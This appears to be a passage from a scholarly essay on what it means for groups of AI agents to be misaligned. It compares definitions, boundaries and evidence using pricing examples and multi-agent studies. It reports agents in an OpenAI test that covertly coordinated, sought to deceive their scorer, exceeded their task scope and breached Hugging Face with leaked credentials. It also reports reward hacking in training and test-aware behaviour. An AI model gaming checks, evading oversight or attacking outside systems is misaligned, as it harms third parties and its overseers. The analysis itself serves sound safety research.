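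Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to human groups and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents, then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Anthropic separately ran 400 episodes per model, in which four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or investment.

| Who took part | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 38.5% | 60.4% |
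| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | About 85% | Near 100% |
| Anthropic's other models | 17–36% | Near 100% |

The last column shows that the models can reason through these problems alone. GPT-4.1 agents were right less than 1% of the time before talking, and talking helped, but not nearly enough. Guessing between the two options would be right half the time, but most of Anthropic's groups did worse because the shared facts misled them. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but didn't consider that others might know something they hadn't said. Larger groups did worse.

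The two teams disagree about whether better models will solve this. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Anthropic found that performance rose with intelligence, but all its models except Mythos 5 did badly in groups despite near-perfect scores alone. One model's success is little evidence of a trend, but it shows that current systems can succeed. Li and colleagues also got much better results with a simple protocol that structured how the agents communicated.

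### Contradiction and ignorance

A group that fails a hidden-profile task reaches a coherent answer, perhaps unanimously, but the answer is wrong because its members never shared the decisive facts. The discursive dilemma can arise even when every member has all the facts.

In the payment case, the reviewers could disagree because they have different information or because they understand the law differently. The company can find out which by giving every reviewer the whole file. If only B had seen that the recipient was under sanctions, A and C would now change their minds about whether the payment was lawful. If all three had already read the same documents and understood the law differently, the contradiction would remain. A protocol that makes each reviewer report what only it knows would solve the problem of missing information but might not resolve a disagreement about the law. Agreeing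 on a voting procedure would resolve that disagreement but might leave some reviewers without information they need.

List and Pettit suggest that discussion may bring members' views close enough together for majority voting to work. But if the members converge on what they all already knew, they can remove the contradiction while losing a decisive fact that only some of them had. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that discussion among several agents ended in a wrong judgment in 19.2% of the cases where a model with the full context had answered correctly.

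The distinction also matters for alignment, because an ignorant group has a judgment that a critic can compare with the target and find wrong. But if every member was trying to apply the company's rule, the group made a mistake rather than pursuing a wrong goal. The wrongful payment can count as misaligned with the rule on the relational view, but the agent view gives no reason to call it misaligned.

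Agents can also know the relevant fact, judge it correctly and still act against their judgment because others do. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "However task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. If the agents had voted privately on whether the attack was allowed, most might have said no.

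## Which people, machines and institutions belong to the collective?

The OpenAI agent that carried on because its peers were doing so was part of a group of agents, a test that OpenAI staff had set up, and the company that had trained it. Anyone who calls "the collective" misaligned has to choose which of these they mean. That choice sets the collective's boundary, which determines the people, machines and institutions that count as part of it.

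Even with a formula, someone has to choose whom to count. Adding the customers to the three pricing agents raised the misalignment score that Kierans and colleagues propose from 0 to about 0.24. Also adding the three sellers, who like the price of 20, raises it to 240/650, or about 0.37, although the market hasn't changed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all got software from the same internal server, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave one another messages on it.

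Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI risk research organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

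Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use could not give them the flag. Within four hours, the group had a way to work out any agent's flag without breaking in, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood. But the agents expected the scorer, the program that marks their work, to read the record of their actions and reject any flag they got by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and some hoped that Hugging Face held material showing how it worked. They used login details that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to copy private data and code. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

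OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents trying to find solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check this sorting in detail, and records of earlier attempts could serve either purpose. Still, their reading seems better supported, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The motive also affects where to draw the collective's boundary, because an agent that steals an answer is cheating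 on its own task, while a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the message board.

### Four boundaries for one incident

Each of the following boundaries fits the facts, and each suggests a different repair:

| Boundary | What it includes | What it is misaligned with | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A running copy of a model, with its tools and instructions | The instructions for its task | Training the model to stay within its instructions |
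| The message board | About 1,200 agents and the channel between them | OpenAI's intention that agents work separately, and Hugging Face's wishes about its own systems | Closing the channel, or training agents to distrust strangers' requests |
| The evaluation | The agents, the tasks, the shared server and the staff | The purpose of the test, which was to measure ability safely | Removing impossible tasks and stopping suspicious runs sooner |
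| The company | OpenAI, with its training methods, management and incentives | What the people exposed to the risk would accept | Changing what training rewards and who can halt a test |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) draws the boundary around the single agent when it describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. There is good evidence for that description. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. At least one refused to take part. But it is unclear where a single agent ends. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions of its public products. A critic who blames "the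 model" therefore has to specify the setup.

Some agents' conduct is also hard to explain by looking at each agent alone. Several ended their own runs early, or risked breaking them, so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. Most of these agents thought they were unlikely to pass anyway, but the information was still of no use to them.

The message board explains more of this. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while that agent was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. The group had conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. The group also shared a false belief about the scorer, and that belief explains the attack better than any single agent's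 task does. This may be emergent agency or only close cooperation, but either way the board is a better candidate for a collective agent than the three pricing agents are. However, studying the board alone will not show why so many agents went looking for a way to cheat.

The evaluation is part of the answer. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. People had also seen warning signs. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were using the server as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the server out. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted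 the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know then that the board existed or understand why agents' messages mattered. A new board appeared on 8 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert.

Research on distributed cognition helps describe this failure. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another plotted the position on a chart. Hutchins argued that the team and its instruments worked out the position together, and that no member did so alone. Similarly, the evaluation's ability to notice danger depended on how information moved through it. Some responders knew about the board, but the knowledge did not reach the leaders who could have acted on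 it. On the relational view, the evaluation was misaligned with its purpose, although nobody involved seems to have wanted the attack.

Drawing the boundary around the company brings in events from months earlier. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research tests, and the company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several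 signs.

At this level, what OpenAI intended is a poor standard, because the company's decisions are part of what the critic is judging. A better standard is what Hugging Face, as an affected party, would have accepted. The evidence that competition with rivals made OpenAI hurry is thin. OpenAI's report covers technical lessons and leaves the company's processes for a separate review, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Showing that commercial pressure mattered would require records of how managers weighed delay against risk.

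The collective could extend further still, to the AI industry as a whole. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that the cause may lie partly in training methods the industry shares. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an IANS commentary for security professionals, reports the view that OpenAI's account leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. If companies are allowed to decide for themselves when a test is too dangerous to continue, correcting one company would leave that gap in the rules.

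### Rules for drawing the line

We could include everything that had a causal influence on the result. This has the advantage of ignoring job titles and company structure, and it helps identify what would have to change to prevent a repeat. But the chain of causes has no natural end. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident, strangers left login details online, and Hugging Face's software had weaknesses. All of these influenced the result, yet it would be odd to say that Hugging Face belonged to the collective that attacked it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a similar objection to theories that extend the mind into notebooks and tools, arguing that influencing a process is not the same as being part of it.

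One way to limit the causal rule is to draw the line where interaction becomes weak. The economist Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems have parts whose members interact much more with one another than with anything outside. The agents on the board fit this description well, but the line would exclude OpenAI's staff because they had so little contact with the agents, even though that lack of contact was one of the things that went wrong. A boundary drawn this way will tend to leave out people who ought to have intervened.

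Defining the collective by shared goals gives a tighter group. Shared goals explain why an agent with nothing to gain would help, and they match our ordinary idea of acting together. However, a shared goal is not enough to make an agent a member. Many agents that never found the board presumably also wanted to pass an impossible test, and it would be strange to count them as members of a group they had never heard of. The rule also excludes too much. Each of the three pricing agents wants profit for its own seller, so they share no goal and would not count as a collective, even though their combined behaviour is what worries the customers.

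Another possible test of membership is the authority to stop or change the system. This test picks out people who can intervene, which suits anyone who defines misalignment as losing the ability to steer the system. It would include the staff on call in June. But it would leave out the agents, which did the damage without any authority, and bring in Hugging Face, which cut off the attackers' access on 13 July. It also fails in the cases that most need a boundary. If nobody has the authority to change the price of 20, the collective has no members by this test.

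Legal responsibility has the advantage that courts and legislatures settle it in public, often before anything goes wrong, and victims know whom to sue. It is a good guide to who should pay for a harm, but a poor guide to what is producing it. A company can change who is liable by moving part of its work to a contractor or a subsidiary, without changing what its agents do. Present law does not treat AI agents as persons who can be liable, so this criterion would leave them out of the collective altogether. It would also treat three sellers whose agents match prices without any agreement as three separate businesses.

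The remaining rule lets the analyst's purpose decide. A developer who wants to retrain a model can reasonably study single agents, while a security team studies the message board and a regulator studies the company. There is then no uniquely correct boundary. The danger is that people can choose the boundary that gives the verdict they want. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed to seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training.

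There may be innocent reasons for such limits. The investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, and the company twice invited them back and gave them more data. They praised its openness. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. METR has itself argued for inquiries that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When the organization under investigation sets the limits, the findings can be accurate within them and still put the fault in the wrong place.

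Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and co-authors describe a related mistake in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They call it the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system in which a standard such as fairness has to hold. Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions may pass a statistical test of fairness, but judges may follow some of its recommendations and override others. An analyst who examines only the software can therefore call it fair while the court's decisions are unfair. Selbst and co-authors recommend including the people and institutions around a tool in the analysis.

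Followed without limit, this advice would make every boundary as wide as society, and nobody could test a claim about misalignment at that scale. It works better as a check on a boundary that the analyst has already chosen for a stated purpose. Someone who blames the message board can widen the boundary to include the evaluation and ask whether the explanation or the repair changes. Here it does, because closing this message board would leave the impossible tasks in place, and agents had already set up a new board after OpenAI rebuilt the server. When widening the boundary further changes neither, the analyst has a reason to stop. Choosing the purpose before looking at the result also makes it harder to set the boundary around whoever is convenient to blame.

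### Many hands

Widening the boundary of the collective can spread responsibility among so many that nobody is clearly responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where teams write, combine and operate the software that does harm.

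Many people contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Some designed the training rewards, others set up the shared server, others judged in June that the run could continue, and others approved the restart in July. None of them chose to attack anyone. Hundreds of AI agents also contributed, which makes it easy for the people involved to blame the agents.

Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they did, what they could have foreseen, and whether they had good excuses. Officials can also be responsible for an organisation's procedures, for example if those procedures give a worrying report no route to someone with the power to act. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how much subordinates decide, and blaming the whole group equally, because that treats the person who objected like the person who didn't care. His approach requires detailed records, and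 small faults may add up to less blame than the damage seems to deserve. List's proposal to hold the company itself responsible is one way to assign the remaining blame.

A person can belong to a misaligned collective without being to blame for what it does. An investigator might include the staff on call during an attack, because the attack is hard to explain without their decision, and still conclude that they acted reasonably given what they knew.

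### When the people who judge are also members

Including people in the collective raises a further difficulty, because their will can become both part of what we judge and the standard we judge it by. Suppose we include OpenAI's staff in the evaluation and say that it should do what the staff accept. On 27 June staff accepted that the run could continue, so by this standard the evaluation was aligned that day, although agents were already breaking its rules. The same problem can arise for a whole society if the public belongs to the collective and the target is the public's will. In the worst case, whatever the collective does counts as what its members want, and it can never be misaligned.

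Excluding people from the collective would avoid the circularity, but it would often be inaccurate. The pricing agents can charge 20 only because ten customers keep paying it, and a company's AI systems act on what its staff and users ask for.

A better solution is to separate a person's roles. A traffic jam consists of drivers, yet every driver wants to get home sooner. We can compare what the drivers do together with what each of them wants without circularity. In the same way, customers take part in the market when they buy, and they judge it when they say which prices they would accept. Buying at a price of 20 is not itself such a judgment, because the only alternative is to go without.

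Separate roles are not enough if the collective also changes what its members want. We can state the problem with a little notation. Let $b$ be what the collective does, let $T(b)$ be what people come to endorse when it does that, and let $d$ measure the difference between the two. A careless definition puts the degree of misalignment at

$$d\big(b,\,T(b)\big).$$

Once customers have grown used to a price of 20 and think it fair, $T(20) = 20$ and the difference is zero. The same would be true of any price to which people fully adapted. The circle disappears if we measure instead

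$$d\big(b,\,T(b_0)\big),$$

where $b_0$ is a reference case that does not depend on what the collective actually did. The town where sellers still compete could serve as the reference case. If customers there think 10 fair, the difference is 10.

Someone has to choose the reference case and defend it. Großmann sees a similar problem in judging a system by its eventual consequences, because the verdict depends on how long one waits. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention might have fitted everyone's intentions at the time, but critics could still call the system misaligned decades later if the technology did great harm. The reference case is easier to choose for OpenAI's evaluation, because the rule that agents should work in isolation existed before the run and the decision of 27 June did not repeal it.

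Definitions that don't rely on what people want avoid part of the difficulty, because an observer can measure customers' gains whether or not the customers belong to the collective. A definition of steering capacity still has to treat the people as a distinct part of the whole, as the counterfactual test does. If we count everyone and everything in the market as one collective, it always seems to steer itself, since its members produce whatever price results.

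## What would count as evidence under each definition?

After drawing a boundary, investigators still have to decide what to look for and what to compare it with. In the pricing case, the price of 20 alone is weak evidence of whether the town's market is misaligned. To assess welfare, an investigator would ask what a unit costs to supply. To assess democratic will, they would look for a law. An investigator who thinks that only collective agents can be misaligned would want to experiment on the agents.

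The table covers the four alignment targets, followed by the two views that look at goals.

| Definition | What would support "misaligned" | Baseline | Time needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | People's combined gains are lower than they could have been | A named alternative that was attainable, with a stated weight for each person | Long enough for delayed costs and benefits to appear, up to a date set in advance | No attainable alternative would have done better |
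| Collective endorsement | Informed people reject the result | The views of people whom the AI systems have not influenced | Weeks for a survey or panel, and a repeat once people have lived with the result | People accept the result after learning the facts |
| Democratic will | The systems act against a decision that is in force | The decision and the procedure that produced it | Only the period since the decision | The community never decided the matter, changed its mind or delegated it |
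| Steering capacity | A change that most people want does not happen in time | A specific change, with a deadline and a limit on its cost | As long as the slowest acceptable route to the change | The change happens, in earnest or in a trial |
| A collective agent's goals | The group keeps pursuing one wrong result after its members, prompts or incentives change | What the members would do if each pursued only its own goals | Several experiments, with time to adapt after each | The members' own goals predict the behaviour equally well |
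| Conflict among members | Members hold goals that cannot all be met | Goals that are fully compatible | Hardly any, because an investigator can compare goals before anyone acts | The goals turn out to be compatible |

### One market, several verdicts

Suppose the investigator spends a year on the market and establishes the following:

- All three agents charged 20 throughout, and a unit normally cost 10.
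- In a nearby town where sellers still compete, most people who heard these facts called the price unfair.
- The law forbids sellers to agree on prices, but the agents exchanged no messages.
- The town could extend the law to cover matched prices, which would take six months.
- When Ada's cost rose to 15 for a month, her agent went on selling at 20.

On the welfare definition, the market is misaligned, because total gains were about 50 a month lower than they could have been, or 600 over the year. It is also misaligned with what informed people would endorse, if the nearby town is a fair stand-in for them. Nothing suggests that it is misaligned with democratic will, since nobody broke a law and the town has never voted on matched prices. On the steering definition, the answer depends on whether six months is quick enough, which the town should have decided beforehand.

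The behaviour of Ada's agent is evidence against there being a collective agent, because a collective agent would have let the other two sellers serve her customers. On the score that Kierans and colleagues propose, the agents agree perfectly about the price but conflict over who makes the ten sales.

These verdicts are consistent with the same facts because each comes from comparing the market with something different. The town council could accept them all and learn, while there is still time to change the market, that it is serving its customers badly. Another year of observation won't settle the disagreement among people who insist that one verdict is what "misaligned" really means.

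The definitions also differ in how early evidence becomes available. An investigator can compare the agents' goals on the first day and could test within months whether the town has the power to change the price. Evidence about welfare builds up only as customers lose money, at 150 a month, so a regulator who accepts only that evidence is choosing to let some of the harm happen first.

Evidence against misalignment is weaker than evidence for it. One clear breach shows that the agents went against a vote, but a year of obedience doesn't show that they will always obey. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that a system is aligned over an unlimited range of situations. The evidence in the table's last column can therefore rebut a particular claim of misalignment without establishing that the system is aligned.

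### Fixing the target before the outcome

Großmann argues against skipping the baselines and treating the damage itself as evidence. People use "misaligned" in two senses, he says, one for a departure from a specified target and the other for behaviour that leads to harm. The mistake is to infer from harm that a system departed from what people intended. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. An investigator who chooses among these after seeing the damage will nearly always find one that the result violates. "Misaligned" would then explain every failure, and no evidence could show that the label was wrong.

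An aligned system may also cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Some effects depend on facts that nobody could have known. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same help could now be useful to someone who wants to cause disease. For these reasons, he wants investigators to specify the target in advance.

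Großmann's warning does not rule out the welfare definition, even though that definition relies only on outcomes as evidence. The definition compares people's situation with an attainable alternative, whereas being harmed usually means being worse off than before. Suppose the cost of a unit doubles from 10 to 20 and the agents raise their price from 10 to 20. Ten customers drop out and the customers' total gain falls from 200 to 50. Yet no other price would produce higher total gains, so the market is not misaligned with welfare. Now suppose instead that the agents are charging 20 at a cost of 10, and when the cost falls to 5 they lower their price to 19. No customer loses and the sellers earn more. But total gains are 214.5 when they could be 300, so the shortfall has grown from 50 to 85.5. Harm in the everyday sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment under this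 definition.

His warning does apply to the choices that go into the comparison, especially the date on which it ends. Suppose the agents charge 20 for a year and the sellers spend 300 of their profit on a machine, which they could not have afforded at a price of 10. The machine cuts the cost of a unit to 6, and the agents charge 6 from then on. The first year costs 600 in lost gains plus 300 for the machine. In the second year total gains are 280 a month instead of 200, which adds 960. An investigator who stops after one year finds people 900 worse off than they could have been, and one who stops after two years finds them 60 better off. Either date may be defensible, but the investigator should choose it before seeing the figures, just as medical researchers register which results they will measure before a trial begins.

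Großmann's comparison with negligence law fits a population less well. Courts ask what was knowable at the time because they are deciding whether to blame someone. If no one holds the market's goals, an investigator has nobody's foresight to assess, and calling the market misaligned doesn't by itself blame anyone. Suppose a cheaper way of making the good existed all along, but no one knew of it until later. A critic can reasonably say that the market fell short of what was possible while excusing everybody in it. So the rule against choosing a standard afterwards should still apply to populations, but the standard need not be limited to what was knowable at the time.

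The steering definition fits his argument better, since it doesn't rely on harm. Under this definition, a market that charges 10 is misaligned if nobody can change it, even before anyone loses anything. An investigator still has to name in advance the change the system should allow, because every system resists some change. No order could keep the price at 5 for long when a unit costs 10, and a critic who chose that example afterwards could condemn any market. The town might instead write down in January that it should be able to move the price to any figure between 10 and 20 within six months, then test this by ordering a price of 15 for a month.

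Such a trial is limited evidence, because the agents might accept a price of 15 for a month but resist a permanent price of 10. AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Großmann reports a finding by Deckenbach and others that models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests. An order that the town issued in earnest would be better evidence than a drill that everyone expected.

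Bad outcomes are still a reason to look more closely. OpenAI has AI models search past conversations with ChatGPT for signs that a user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused it. The company says it does not treat users' sentiment as a goal. An unhappy user may have received bad news, so the company uses the change in mood to decide which conversations to examine, and judges ChatGPT by what it did. A town could treat a jump in prices in the same way.

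### A team of agents and a published specification

Researchers who study groups of AI agents generally define alignment before they report results, but their definitions differ. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of agents behaves as well as a single agent running the same model. They define such a team, which they call an AI organisation, as agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

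The study used 12 tasks in which ethics and business goals conflict. Ten were requests to a consultancy, modelled on large enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and notes that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minorities and keep extending their loans. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommender for a platform where false stories tend to attract more views, and the other was a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating someone costs eight times as much as sending them home.

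In the consultancy, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the same roles, and had to simulate the discussion before writing its proposal. AI models from several companies then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains its Claude models to follow.

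With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics across the ten consultancy tasks. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned close to full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. In an organisation, the agents that were willing to help stopped emailing those that weren't. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained.

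They also paid members of the public to rate 74 of the proposals, without telling them which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the AI graders gave 0.42 and 0.85. The gap in people's ratings was in the same direction but smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed.

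One of the software runs shows how a team can go wrong without any member aiming at the result. One agent wrote documentation saying that the recommender should limit false stories, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. More generally, agents with narrow tasks tended to drop ethical constraints that weren't written into their part of the work.

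The gap varied across the five models the researchers tried. It was as large with Sonnet 4 as with Opus 4.1, but mostly absent with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. For GPT-4.1, this was partly because the single agent also scored badly. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task.

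A small average gap can hide occasional bad results. Organisations that used Opus 4.5 still produced a few consultancy proposals with very low ethics scores. The researchers ran each consultancy scenario 15 times, and a fault that occurs in one run in ten has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in 15 runs (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Großmann adds that a rare fault still causes many failures when people use a system millions of times.

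The target in this experiment is the developer's published specification, which is not one of the four targets in the table. It meets Großmann's demand, because Anthropic wrote it before the agents started work. But Shen and colleagues say they did not measure whether the behaviour was ethical in any broader sense. The bank never carried out a proposal, so nobody's welfare changed. The human ratings come closest to evidence about endorsement, since raters had to judge what each proposal would do in practice, though the raters were not the bank's borrowers. The experiment is also indirectly linked to democratic will, because each scenario is based on conduct that a public agency had treated as unlawful, but the graders scored ethics, not legality. The tasks were designed to create conflicts between profit and ethics, so the figures don't indicate how often teams will behave worse than single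 agents in ordinary use.

### A population and its own default

De Marzo and his colleagues use "misaligned" in a very different sense in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. In their basic simulation, 50 agents all run the same language model, and each supports one of two opposing opinions. At every step the simulation picks one agent at random, shows it which opinion each of the others supports, and asks which one it wants to support. The agents keep no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political but some not, such as pizza and pasta.

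They found that one rule described nearly all the combinations well:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The collective opinion $m$ is the number of agents that support the first opinion minus the number that support the second, divided by the total number of agents. It is 0 when the agents split evenly and 1 or −1 when they all agree. The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The bias $h$ measures how far the model leans towards one opinion regardless of the other agents' opinions, and is positive when it favours the first. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so $P$ runs from 0 to 1.

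Take $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, a slight preference for the first opinion. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. When 90% of the agents hold the second opinion, $m$ is −0.8, and the probability drops to about 6%. Such a group stays where it is, with roughly 96% of its members supporting an opinion that they would reject if they started from an even split. A stronger bias would free it. The critical value is

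$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For $\beta = 2$ it is about 0.27. With a bias below that, the group can get stuck, and with a larger one it will return to the opinion it favours. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, agents follow one another too weakly for the group to get stuck at all.

With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group could get stuck. The researchers report about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model they tested. To check the formula, they started groups with nearly everyone on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs for each model, and the critical value separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. They also added agents that never changed their minds, then removed them. In one case, 35 such agents permanently shifted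 a group of 50. For some other pairs, agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

The baseline for these results is the opinion the group reaches from an even start. A group that would have settled on pizza but stays with pasta counts as misaligned. If a model's default were to doubt climate change, a population that got stuck accepting it would count as misaligned too. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a shifted population would systematically depart from human values, but that follows only if people share the model's default, and the researchers did not ask any people. The agents also only picked one of two labels, so it is uncertain how far the rule holds when an agent has a task, reasons at length or can check the facts.

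The researchers also tested five wordings of the instructions on three models and three pairs. The S-shaped curve appeared in every case, but the fitted values of $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough that a pair could get stuck under one wording and not under another. The evidence that conformity can trap a population of this kind is therefore stronger than the evidence about any particular opinion.

### Other uses of the same word

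Both experiments treat misalignment as a state that a group ends up in, whereas *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a starting condition. The paper simulates a community whose agents talk, explore and compete for resources, and varies how common particular human values are among them. Getting certain values wrong led individual agents to deceive and try to gain power, and sometimes caused the whole community to collapse. Treating misalignment as the cause and collapse as the effect avoids the circularity that worries Großmann, because a community could in principle have the wrong values and survive.

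Others use "alignment" to mean something unrelated to human values. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to mean that agents have come to agree, so three pricing agents that all charge 20 would count as perfectly aligned. Carichon and colleagues try to combine these senses. They call an agent aligned in a society if its objectives fit those of other agents well enough to get tasks done, without upsetting the balance among users' preferences and values or endangering humanity's well-being. These criteria are sensible, but an investigator would need separate evidence for each and would have to decide what to conclude when an agent meets only some of them.

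A headline that agents "became misaligned in groups" could therefore refer to any of these results. Results from studies with different baselines shouldn't be added up as evidence for a single claim.

### Showing that a group has a goal of its own

The agent view requires more evidence than any other definition in the table. Its proponents must show that the group departed from a target and that the group has a goal that explains the departure. Usually the departure could also be explained by each member pursuing its own goal, a bias shared by copies of one model, or the effect of a prompt or reward. If one of these explanations is right, the group's behavior should change when the members, prompts or incentives change, whereas a group with its own goal should find another way to reach it.

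The price of 20 is poor evidence that the three pricing agents form a collective agent, because it is just as likely if they are separate. An investigator who starts by giving the collective agent one chance in ten, or odds of 1 to 9, should have the same odds after seeing the price. Now suppose Ada's cost rises to 15, and her agent would stop selling with probability 0.8 if the three formed one agent and 0.05 if they did not. Seeing it stop would multiply the odds by 16, to 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64%. A second, independent test of the same strength would raise the probability to about 97%. These numbers are invented, and the second test would add little if one hidden fact, such as a payment to Ada, explained both results.

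The investigator could also replace Ben's agent with one from a different developer, or reward Cleo's agent for the number of units it sells. Based on the members' goals alone, we would expect Cleo's agent to cut its price in response to the new reward. A collective with a goal might instead give Cleo a larger share of the sales to preserve the total profit. The change should be small enough for the group to respond to it, because even a company that has goals would change them if its whole board were bribed.

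A collective goal has to persist, but persistence alone doesn't show that a group has one. De Marzo and colleagues simulated populations of agents that remember nothing and get a new random name at every step, so replacing one with another copy changes nothing. A group can therefore keep what looks like a settled view long after the agents that produced it have gone. But the final opinion depends on where the group started, which is odd for something pursuing a goal. Groups of Gemma agents did reach the same opinion from every starting point when the topic was renewable energy or fossil fuels, though each agent's own bias explains this equally well, without a collective goal.

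The organisations that Shen and colleagues built pass some of these tests. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 members with different structures, roles and communication patterns, and the arrangement had little effect on the lower ethics scores. Changing the members and their prompts did have an effect. The gap nearly vanished in two settings with Opus 4.5, and ethics scores rose with the share of agents whose prompts didn't encourage them to ignore ethics. The goal itself came from the client's request. This suggests that the problem came from the models and their instructions rather than from a goal the organisation acquired.

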